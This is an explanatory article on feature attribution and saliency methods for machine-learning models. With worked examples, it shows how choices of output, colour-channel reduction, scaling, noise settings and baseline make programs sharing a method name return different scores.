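# How feature attribution and saliency method names hide implementation choices

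## What a feature attribution is and what its name leaves open

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It takes the model and one input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and returns a number for each feature of that input. The numbers divide the credit for the output among the features. The best-known methods are gradient saliency, integrated gradients and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). People use them to debug models, to give reasons for automated decisions and, in the sciences, to look for mechanisms that a model may have learned from data.

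None of these names fully specifies a calculation. Two programs that both offer "integrated gradients" can return different scores for the same model and input, because the people who wrote or ran them made different choices about details the name doesn't specify.

### Models, logits and gradients

For this purpose, a model is a function that takes in numbers, called features, and outputs a number. The features might be income and debt in a lending model, or the brightness values of the pixels in an image classifier. A classifier outputs several numbers, one raw score, or logit, for each class it can recognise. A last step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For instance, logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. An attribution explains one of these outputs at a time.

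The gradient is the list of slopes of the output, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Gradients take little computation, which largely explains their popularity. According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a program needs only one or a few passes through a network to get all the slopes, whereas altering the features one by one takes at least one run per feature. A small colour photograph can have 150,000 features. When the features are pixels, a program can draw the scores as a picture with the same shape as the photograph, called a saliency map.

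### Three answers from one linear model

The meaning of "importance" is open even for a very simple model. For example, the model f = 3a + b outputs 16 for an input with a = 2 and b = 10. If a averages 4 and b averages 9 across the data set, the output at that average point is 21.

| Meaning of "importance" | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Coefficient times value | 6 | 10 | 16 |
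| Coefficient times distance from the average | −6 | 1 | −5 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the scores differ. The coefficients make a three times as important as b. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value gives b the higher score. If we measure each value from its average instead, a gets a large negative score, because this input has less of a than usual and the shortfall lowers the output.

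All three readings appear in the research literature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, call the coefficients a natural attribution for a linear model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, note that practitioners regularly inspect coefficient times value when they debug predictions. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, applied integrated gradients to a neural network's climate forecasts and measured every input relative to the average state.

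The coefficient measures how much the output changes when the input changes, while the two products measure how much of the output to credit to the input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with a formula for a saver's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The coefficients show that the next euro should go into the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much per euro. But if the saver had put 1,000 euros into the first and only 50 into the second, the first would account for 1,050 euros of the final sum and the second for 500. Ancona and colleagues call scores like the coefficients local and scores like these contributions global.

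Confusing a feature's contribution to the output with the output's sensitivity to that feature can do harm. For f = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1), Hui and colleagues compute a gradient of (1, −1). Integrated gradients multiply each feature's distance from a reference input by the average slope along the path between the two inputs. With a reference of zero, they come to (1, 1), because each feature contributed 1 to the output of 2. This divides the credit correctly, but it is useless as a direction for changing the input, since raising both features by the same amount leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged. Hui and colleagues wanted patterns they could use to steer a climate model, so this was a defect for them, though it need not matter to someone who only wants to know how much each feature contributed.

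*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can satisfy both the local and the global notion. The linear case shows why. Scores that depend only on the slopes are the same at every input, so they cannot add up to an output that changes with the input.

### Completeness and implementation invariance

The demand that scores account for the output is completeness. It requires the attributions to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, the reference input against which the method compares the actual one. With x for the input, x′ for the baseline and φᵢ for the score of feature i:

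φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

In the table, coefficient times value is complete for a baseline of zero (16 = 16 − 0), and coefficient times distance is complete for a baseline at the average (−5 = 16 − 21). The coefficients add up to 4, which matches neither difference.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many lists of scores satisfy completeness, because there is one prediction but as many unknown scores as features. For a baseline of zero, (16, 0) and (−100, 116) are as complete as (6, 10). Researchers therefore add further conditions, or axioms. Two common ones are that a feature which never affects the output scores zero, and that the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions.

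Taimeskhanov and Garreau work out how far these conditions determine the scores. In f = 3a + b, the part 3a depends only on a, so b must receive none of its change and a must receive all of it, 3(a − a′), where a′ is the baseline value. Likewise, b receives b − b′. Each feature's score is therefore its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, and only the baseline is left to choose. For a curved model there is also a remainder, which they show is at most a multiple of the model's greatest curvature, given a continuity condition. They still think completeness is too restrictive and keep only the condition about sums.

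Implementation invariance is the property that two models computing the same function receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with two small networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks f and g agree at every input, and both give 1 at (3, 1). Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero are (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT, a method that carries differences from a reference backwards through the network unit by unit, gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g. Its results differ because the networks subtract 1 in different places. In g, an inner unit subtracts it, so x₁ contributes 2 instead of 3, while x₂ contributes its full −1. In f, the subtraction happens just before the outer unit. That unit's input rises by 2, from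 −1 to 1, but its output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions.

The "implementation" in implementation invariance is that of the model being explained. The axiom constrains how one fixed method treats two models, so two programs with the same method name can both satisfy it and still disagree. For the linear model above, one program might use a baseline of zero and return (6, 10), while another uses the average and returns (−6, 1). Sarpong and Commey (2026) caution in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the entries in their table of methods and axioms hold for the canonical formulations, and that software may differ.

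### Five choices, and two that come afterwards

Sarpong and Commey's survey, which draws on 105 works, sorts attribution methods by five choices: value function, reference, path, perturbation distribution and conservation rule. A small model that multiplies two features, f = x₁·x₂, evaluated at the input (1, 1), can show the first four.

The value function is the rule that assigns the model an output when only some features are known. SHAP needs one because its scores are Shapley values. A Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added, so calculating it requires outputs for inputs with features missing. Suppose only x₁ = 1 is known. If the program sets the missing x₂ to 0, the output is 0. If it instead fills in x₂ from data rows in which x₁ is also 1, and the two features are always equal in those data, the output is 1.

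The reference is the baseline, or a collection of baselines. Sarpong and Commey calculate that, for this model, integrated gradients gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). In the second case, only x₂ differs from the baseline, so only x₂ can receive a nonzero attribution.

The path is the route from baseline to input along which a method adds up the slopes. Integrated gradients uses a straight line. A route from (0, 0) that raises x₁ to 1 and then raises x₂ gives attributions of (0, 1), because the slope for x₁ equals x₂, which is zero while x₁ rises. Raising x₂ first gives (1, 0). The attributions sum to 1 on every route, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one. The argument for the straight line is instead a proof by Sundararajan and colleagues that it is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

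For methods that alter the input at random and record the outputs, the perturbation distribution affects the scores. LIME, the best-known of these methods, fits a simple linear model to the results and uses the slopes as scores. Suppose a program sets each feature to zero half the time, independently, and fits an ordinary unweighted linear model. Each feature then scores 0.5. If the program leaves each feature on nine times out of ten, each scores 0.9. If it instead makes small random changes around (1, 1), the expected slope is 1.

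The conservation rule applies to methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output's score back through the network layer by layer. At each unit, a propagation rule divides the score among the inputs. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 3 and −1 and has a score of 2 to pass back. A proportional rule gives the inputs 3 and −1, while a rule that doubles positive contributions before calculating the shares gives them 2.4 and −0.4. Both pairs add up to 2, so both rules satisfy conservation.

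These five choices overlap. For example, replacing a missing feature with zero sets both the value function and the reference. The choices also make some methods look more fully specified than they are. The plain gradient needs no baseline, path or rule for missing features, yet programs that compute it still produce different maps.

Some of that variation comes from choices about sampling and display, made after the mathematics is settled. Exact Shapley values require an output for every subset of the features, which is more than a million subsets for 20 features. Most programs for large models sample these subsets, so the scores vary with the sample size and the random seed. Integrated gradients involve no randomness, but a program still has to replace an integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, and advise developers to check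 that the scores add up as completeness requires.

Display covers the steps between the scores and the picture. A program may drop the signs, rescale the scores, clip the largest or smooth the map. Dropping the signs turns the scores (−6, 1) into (6, 1), and rescaling them so that the largest is 1 gives roughly (1, 0.17). The reader can no longer tell that *a* lowered the output. Sarpong and Commey leave both matters out of their five choices, though they include them in their reporting checklist.

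### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy when people take two things to be the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy when people take one thing for two because it has two names. The first idea is usually credited to Edward Thorndike, and Truman Kelley, his former doctoral student, named the pair in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927). In mental testing, their field, a test with a new label such as "emotional intelligence" may turn out to measure ordinary IQ. Both fallacies are common in writing on attribution. Completeness is also called "summation to delta" and "efficiency", as Ancona and colleagues note, which is a jangle. The word is also a jingle, because Wang and colleagues use it to mean either that the scores add up to the output or that they add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. For f = 3a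 + b + 4 at the earlier input, with a baseline of zero, the first total is 20 and the second is 16. "Global" is another jingle. Ancona and colleagues use it for a score for one input relative to a baseline, while Hui and colleagues use it for a pattern across many inputs. The problem extends well beyond attribution. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticises papers on fairness for borrowing "disparate impact" from legal doctrine as a name for simple equations.

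### Measuring how far two attributions agree

Researchers who compare attributions often use Spearman correlation, which measures the agreement between two rankings. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, and values near 0 mean that the rankings have little to do with each other. For n features without ties, where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6·(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n·(n² − 1))

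Spearman correlation (ρ) depends only on how the scores rank the features. If one program scores four features (8, 5, 2, 1) and another scores them (50, 90, 3, 1), the top two swap places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between attributions of the same prediction was below 0.5. They do not consider this a malfunction, because many of the methods compute different quantities.

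For saliency maps there is also SSIM, the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images are patch by patch. A small window slides over both images, and at each position the index compares the average brightness of the two patches, their contrast, and whether light and dark fall in the same places. For patches p and q:

SSIM = (2μₚμ_q + c₁)(2σₚ_q + c₂) / ((μₚ² + μ_q² + c₁)(σₚ² + σ_q² + c₂))

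Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σₚ_q is the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The final SSIM score is the average over all windows. It is 1 for identical images and can fall below zero when one is like a negative of the other. Spearman correlation ignores pixel positions, so scrambling the pixels of both maps in the same way leaves it unchanged. This scrambling generally changes SSIM, because it changes which pixels are in each patch.

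## Gradient saliency: signs, colour channels, scaling and the choice of output

Programs for gradient saliency produce different maps because the name doesn't specify which output to differentiate or how to process the gradients before displaying them.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, describe the method cited in later software. They start from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's coefficient gives its importance, and treat a neural network as roughly linear near a given photograph. They differentiate the class logit with respect to the pixel values, take the absolute values of the derivatives, and give each pixel the largest of its three colour-channel values. For the maps in their paper, they averaged the results over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

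Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, cites this paper in the documentation of its Saliency class, but the class follows only part of the paper's method. By default it drops the gradient's signs, though setting the option "abs" to False keeps them. It returns a map of the same shape as the input, with three numbers for every colour pixel. It doesn't average over crops, and it differentiates whatever output the user selects. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* page describes the method simply as returning the gradient, so someone who has read only that page might expect signed values. Xplique, another library, does take the largest absolute value over the channels.

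### Logit or probability

Simonyan and colleagues explain their choice of logits in the part of their paper about generating an image that a network scores highly for a given class. A program can raise the probability of "cat" by lowering the logits of all other classes, and they wanted an image that showed the cat class itself. They also tried probabilities, but the images were less clear. They then used the logit for saliency maps too, without arguing for it separately.

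Captum's documentation illustrates the Saliency class with a model that returns probabilities. Many PyTorch classifiers return logits instead, and the same line of code then gives the gradient of a logit. The two gradients are related by a formula. With f_k for the logit of class k, p_k for its probability and ∇ for the gradient:

∇p_c = p_c · Σ_k p_k (∇f_c − ∇f_k)

The gradient of a probability is therefore a weighted sum of comparisons between class c and the other classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM, a method that draws coarse heatmaps from the gradients at a late layer of the network. The proof applies to the map before Grad-CAM's last step, which removes the negative values. A region that raises the logits of two classes equally cancels out of the comparison between them. In one of the paper's examples, a map for a class other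 than boxer highlights a boxer dog when it is computed from the logit, but not when it is computed from the probability.

A logit map for "cat" may highlight fur, while a probability map highlights whatever separates cats from dogs. Both can be useful, but there is a reason to distrust the logit map in particular.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider what happens if someone adds one function of the input, g(x), to all the logits of a classifier. The probability of class c is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so the added function cancels:

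exp(f_c + g) / Σ_k exp(f_k + g) = exp(g)·exp(f_c) / (exp(g)·Σ_k exp(f_k)) = p_c

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient from ∇f_c to ∇f_c + ∇g. Since g can be any differentiable function, a logit's saliency map at a given input can be made to look like anything.

For example, suppose a classifier has two features, x₁ for how furry an animal looks and x₂ for how pointed its ears are. The logits are x₂ for "cat" and −x₂ for "dog". At the input (1, 1), the logits are 1 and −1, which give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Adding g = 3x₁ to both logits raises them to 4 and 2 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

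| Output differentiated | Gradient before | Gradient after |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "cat" | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Probability of "cat" | (0, 0.21) | (0, 0.21) |

Fur has no effect on either probability, but in the second logit map it is the most important feature.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect in an image classifier. It adds the same term to every logit, one that depends strongly on the units at one corner of the network's final pooling layer. This badly distorts Grad-CAM maps meant to locate a soccer ball when they are computed from logits, but doesn't change them when they are computed from probabilities.

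A classifier's probabilities therefore do not determine the gradients of its logits. Standard training doesn't determine them either, because its loss depends only on the probability given to the correct class. Whether logit maps violate implementation invariance depends on what counts as the model's function. If the function outputs probabilities, the two models above compute the same function but receive different attributions, which violates the axiom. If it outputs logits, they compute different functions and the axiom doesn't apply.

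The argument doesn't apply to gradients of probabilities, because ∇g appears in both ∇f_c and ∇f_k in the formula above and cancels in the difference. That doesn't prove these gradients are reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret give a separate argument against the gradient of the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Adding a fine ripple, ε·sin(mx), to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change its slope by up to ε·m. With ε = 0.001 and m = 100,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 while the slope can change by 100. Unlike the first argument, which compares models with exactly the same probabilities, this one compares models that are only nearly the same.

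Neither argument shows that ordinary training produces such models. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients so often look sensible when the probabilities don't require it. They hypothesise that the logits also carry information about which images are likely to occur within a class. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that strengthened or weakened that information. Weakening it gave the noisiest gradients and a test accuracy of 74.87%. Strengthening it gave much clearer gradients but a lower accuracy, at 72.20%. This suggests that a clear logit map is poor evidence of how the network tells classes apart, and Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for that purpose.

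*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also generally favours probabilities but makes an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. When a classifier is very confident, small changes in the input barely affect its probabilities. With two classes and logits that differ by 10, each slope of the probability is only about 0.00005 times the slope of that difference. The paper suggests the logarithm of the probability as a third option. This removes the factor p_c from the formula above, which helps for classes with a low probability. It doesn't help much when the probability is already close to 1, because the comparisons with the other classes all have weights near zero.

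### From three channels to one number

To draw a single-colour map, a program must combine each pixel's three slopes, one each for red, green and blue, into one number. Suppose pixel A has slopes of (3, −3, 0) and pixel B has slopes of (1, 1, 1).

| Reduction | A | B | Meaning, for small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | 3 | Effect of raising all three channels equally |
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 1 | Largest effect of changing one channel |
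| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 3 | Largest effect of changing each channel by the same amount, up or down |
| Sum of positive slopes | 3 | 3 | Effect of raising only the channels that increase the output |

The signed sum ranks pixel B first and gives pixel A a score of zero, while the largest absolute value ranks A first. The two reductions measure different effects. Brightening B changes the output, but brightening A does not, because its red and green slopes cancel. Shifting A's colour from green to red has a large effect.

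Captum can produce either ranking. Its plotting function adds up the channels and then, by default, takes the absolute value of the total. With its default setting, the Saliency class returns the slopes without their signs, so the plot uses 6 for A and 3 for B. With the class's "abs" argument set to False, the slopes keep their signs, those for A cancel in the sum, and the plot uses 0 for A and 3 for B. The plotting function's sign option is "absolute value" in both cases, so the caption "absolute gradient, Captum" fits both plots.

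Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no consensus on how to combine the colour channels into one score per pixel, and tried ten ways. They used computer-generated scenes of simple objects and a network that answers questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. A good map should highlight the object in the question, and they measured this in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that falls on the object. Rank accuracy is the share of the N highest-scoring pixels that fall on the object, where N is the number of pixels in the object.

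The best reduction depended on the measure. Summing the squared channels generally did best on mass accuracy, and taking the largest absolute value did best on rank accuracy. This is partly because squaring gives high scores a larger share of the total. If one pixel on the object scores 3 and three background pixels score 1 each, half of the total is on the object. Squaring the scores raises that share to 0.75 without changing the order of the pixels. A researcher who compares methods by mass accuracy can therefore raise a method's score just by squaring its map.

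Whether to keep the sign also depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that MNIST's handwritten digits are always white on black, so a positive slope reliably counts in favour of the digit. In ordinary photographs, a ball tends to have negative slopes if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. They got clearer saliency maps for such photographs by using absolute values. Dropping the sign can also change the result of a randomization test, as a later section explains.

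### Clipping and scaling

A few pixels often have far steeper gradients than the rest, and if the steepest one sets the top of the colour scale, the map may be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the scores at the 99th percentile. Captum's plotting function instead adds up the scores from smallest to largest until it reaches 98% of the map's total, then uses the score at that point as the maximum of the scale.

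The rules can give very different pictures. Suppose a map has 1,000 pixels, of which 995 score 1 and five score 100. The 99th percentile is 1, so the first rule caps the five outliers at 1 and the whole map has the same brightness. The running total passes 98% of the 1,495 total only at the last outlier, so Captum divides every score by 100, and the map shows five bright dots on a background at 1% brightness.

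Scaling each map to its own range also removes any difference in magnitude between images. If the pixels of one image have slopes of 4, 2 and 1, and those of another have slopes of 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001, dividing each map by its largest value gives (1, 0.5, 0.25) for both. The scaled maps are identical, although the first output is a thousand times as sensitive as the second. Captum prints a warning when the divisor is below 0.00001, so it prints none for 0.004. The function described in *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad*, from the tf-keras-vis documentation, also normalises its maps by default.

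The same problem affects comparisons between classes. To show which parts of a photograph support one class rather than another, Smilkov and colleagues scale each class's map to run from 0 to 1 and subtract one map from the other. If the slopes are (10, 5, 0) for one class and (1, 0.5, 0) for the other, the scaled maps are equal and their difference is zero everywhere, even though the first two pixels affect the first class's logit ten times as strongly as the second's.

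The choice of output sometimes makes no visible difference once a map is scaled. The gradient of a probability and the gradient of its logarithm differ only by the factor p_c, which is the same for every pixel of an image, so the two maps look the same after scaling. For a single gradient, scaling also undoes the shrinkage in confident predictions, unless the gradient values are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. When a method averages gradients over several inputs, however, the factor varies from one input to the next, so the choice of output can change the ranking of the pixels.

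### SmoothGrad and its variants

SmoothGrad is one of these averaging methods. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that the slope for a pixel can fluctuate sharply when the image changes by an amount too small to see. They add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, repeat this n times and take the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f_c(x + noise)

Two variants use the same noisy gradients. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. Suppose four noisy copies of an image give gradients of 2, −2, 2 and −2 for pixel C, and 1 every time for pixel D.

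| Calculation | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (SmoothGrad) | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of squares (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 4 | 1 |
| Variance (VarGrad) | 4 | 0 |
| Square of the mean | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of absolute values | 2 | 1 |

The variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. VarGrad therefore measures how much a slope varies, whatever its average size. For a linear model such as f = 3a + b, it gives every feature a score of zero, because each slope is the same everywhere.

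People also use the names in the first two rows of the table for the calculations in the last two. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines SmoothGrad-Squared as the square of the mean and credits it to *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), but that paper takes the mean of the squares. In Captum, applying the SmoothGrad option to the Saliency class with default settings gives the mean of absolute values, because the class drops the signs before the averaging starts.

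The name "SmoothGrad" has also been used for the squared version. Hooker and colleagues report that the squared version was the default in the method's open-source code, although the SmoothGrad paper doesn't describe it. *NormLime* (2019) followed that default and presented the result to human judges as SmoothGrad. Arras and colleagues tried four formulas under the name, with or without squaring and with or without multiplying by the input, and reported the best.

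The difference is large in the experiments of Hooker and colleagues. They replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest with the average colour, in both training and test images, then trained and tested new networks on the altered images. A larger drop in accuracy means that the method was better at finding informative pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was 76.68% with intact images and 63.53% after they replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels. Replacing the pixels chosen by ordinary SmoothGrad lowered accuracy less than replacing random ones, and often less than replacing those chosen by a single gradient. Replacing the pixels chosen by SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad lowered accuracy far more than replacing random ones.

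Squaring a single gradient, without any noise, raised it from below the random ranking to slightly above. This makes sense, because squaring moves pixels with steep negative slopes from the bottom of the ranking to the top. But that reordering doesn't account for most of the gain from SmoothGrad-Squared, and Hooker and colleagues don't explain the rest.

The amount of noise and the number of samples also affect the maps. Smilkov and colleagues chose their recommended values by looking at maps, and software defaults differ from those values and from each other. The table includes MONAI, a library for medical imaging, and pnpxai's *SmoothGrad* class.

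| Source | Noise (standard deviation) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Smilkov and colleagues, recommended | 10–20% of the input's range | 50 |
| Captum, default | 1.0 in the units of the input | 5 |
| MONAI, default | 15% of the input's range | 25 |
| pnpxai, default | Noise level of 0.1 | 20 |

The effect of Captum's default noise level depends on how the user has prepared the images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is as large as the whole range, and the noise pushes a mid-grey value of 0.5 outside the range in about 62% of samples, compared with fewer than one in a thousand at 15% noise. If the user has standardised the images to run from about −2 to 2.5, the default is roughly 22% of the range, close to the recommendation.

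Some samples leave the valid range even at moderate noise levels, because the noise pushes a fully black pixel below zero half the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to such samples and puts their share at up to 12.62% in a simple experiment.

Arras and colleagues measured how the settings affect accuracy and found that SmoothGrad and VarGrad did best with 300 samples and 5% noise. With those settings, SmoothGrad reached a mass accuracy of 0.60, against 0.49 for the plain gradient. With at least 10% noise and no more than 100 samples, a range that includes the original recommendation, both methods would have scored at least 0.10 lower, which is nearly all of SmoothGrad's advantage. They could find the better settings only because they knew which object each map should highlight, which someone explaining a real prediction usually doesn't know.

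## Integrated gradients: the choice of baseline

The gradient at an input can miss features that the model relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises and then levels off, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient gives x an attribution of zero. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along the line from a baseline, here 0, to the input. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in output.

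For an input x, a baseline x′ and a feature i, the definition is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the feature's average slope along the line, and the factor in front of it is the input multiplier, the feature's value minus its baseline value.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(α) be the model's output at the point x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum of each feature's distance times its slope at that point:

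h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the attributions. The proof works for any baseline, so completeness doesn't help in choosing one.

### Three baselines with the same score

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the model's output is near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output for the input being explained. They also recommend that the baseline contain no signal. Someone could make tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope until a network gave it a score of zero for "elephant", but attributions from that baseline might show traces of the altered photograph. For photographs they suggest a black image, and note that random noise would also qualify.

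Several baselines can meet the first condition and still produce different attributions. The model f = x₁·x₂ outputs 2 at the input (2, 1) and 0 at all three baselines in the table.

| Baseline | Average slopes | Distances | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (0.5, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

Each pair of attributions adds up to 2, but the baseline determines whether the credit is split equally or goes entirely to either feature. The second condition supports choosing (0, 0) only if zero represents absence for both features, which depends on what they measure.

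### Features that equal their baseline

A feature whose value equals its baseline value always scores zero, because its distance from the baseline is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. A model could correctly predict extreme danger because a patient's blood sugar is 0, yet integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline would give blood sugar no credit. Black pixels likewise get no credit when the baseline is black. In one of the paper's photographs, the map for "killer whale" leaves out the black parts of the whale. A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels.

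They also altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images relied heavily on the corner. In an image of a 0, the black corner is the giveaway, but a black baseline would give it a score of zero. (They used training images as baselines, which avoids this.)

"Zero" and "black" can also be different baselines. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, rescaled the pixel values of digit images to run from −0.42 to 2.82, so 0 is a dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white. Tan tested the zero and black baselines separately and got different scores.

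The same ambiguity arises when a change of units moves the zero point. Suppose a model multiplies a temperature in degrees Celsius by 3. At 2 °C it outputs 6, and a baseline of zero gives the temperature an attribution of 6. If someone rewrites the model to take kelvins, it still outputs 6 at that temperature, but a baseline of zero now means absolute zero, where the model outputs −819.45, so the attribution becomes 825.45.

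Kindermans and colleagues tested this with images in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017). They added a constant to the inputs and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it, so that the predictions stayed the same. In Tan's reproduction, the shift changed maps from a zero baseline but not those from a black baseline, because "black" meant the lowest value in each image, which moved with the shift. Shifting the zero baseline by the same amount restored the original map.

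Tan reports that this last remedy fails when the shift varies from pixel to pixel. This conflicts with the algebra, because moving the input and the baseline by the same amount preserves the difference between them, and the gradients also stay the same if the first layer cancels the shift exactly. One possible cause is that the first layer couldn't cancel the shift, since a convolutional layer adds the same offset at every position.

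### Alternatives to a single colour

Researchers have proposed many other baselines for images, most of them to avoid this blindness to one colour.

| Baseline | Construction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Moves each pixel as far as possible from its actual value | Contains the outline of the input |
| Blurred | Smooths the input | Gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours |
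| Uniform noise | Draws each pixel at random from the valid range | Gives little credit to pixels that happen to match |
| Gaussian noise | Adds random noise to the input, or replaces the input with noise | The name covers both versions |
| Maximum entropy | Searches for the input at which the classes are most nearly equally probable | Depends on the model |
| Training data | Uses many training images and averages the attributions | Needs more samples |

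Sturmfels and colleagues create a Gaussian baseline by adding noise to the input. For a linear model such as f = 3a + b, noise above and below the input cancels out, so averaging over many draws gives every feature a score of zero, at least if the program doesn't clip the noise to the valid range. A baseline of noise alone doesn't have this effect.

The maximum-entropy baseline doesn't always fit the advice to choose a baseline with a near-zero output. When all classes are equally probable, each has a probability of 0.001 if there are 1,000 classes, which is near zero, but 0.5 if there are only two.

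The last row of the table describes expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues. A program draws a baseline x′ from the training data and a position α between 0 and 1, both at random, and averages over many draws:

EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

With enough draws, the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the data. A black pixel can now receive credit, because most of the sampled images aren't black at that position. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that the method often gives too much credit to irrelevant background.

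"Training-data average" could mean averaging the attributions or using the average image as a single baseline, and the two can give different results. Suppose the data for f = x₁·x₂ consist of two rows, (0, 1) and (2, 0). At the input (2, 1), the two attributions in the earlier table average to (1, 1). Integrated gradients from the average row, (1, 0.5), gives (0.75, 0.75). The first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 1.5, because the model outputs 0 at each actual row but 0.5 at the average row.

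### Experiments that compare baselines

To test a baseline, researchers usually replace the pixels with the highest attribution scores and measure how far the model's output falls. Choosing what to replace those pixels with is much the same problem as choosing a baseline.

Sturmfels and colleagues did this with 1,000 photographs that a network had classified correctly, replacing pixels with either an average value or blurred ones. Uniform noise and training images did better than most other baselines in both versions. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the replacement pixels were blurred. In a second test, they replaced a box around the centre of mass of each map, and all the baselines did about the same, only slightly better than random maps. They suggest this is because the main object is usually near the centre of the photograph.

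Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, replaced the patches with the highest attribution in 1,000 photographs with random noise and measured the area under the curve of the network's output as it fell. A lower area is better. For one network, the area was 23.63 with a zero baseline and 21.51 with a single noise baseline. Averaging over 20 noise baselines made the maps visibly smoother but only reduced the area to 21.43. Results were similar for a second network.

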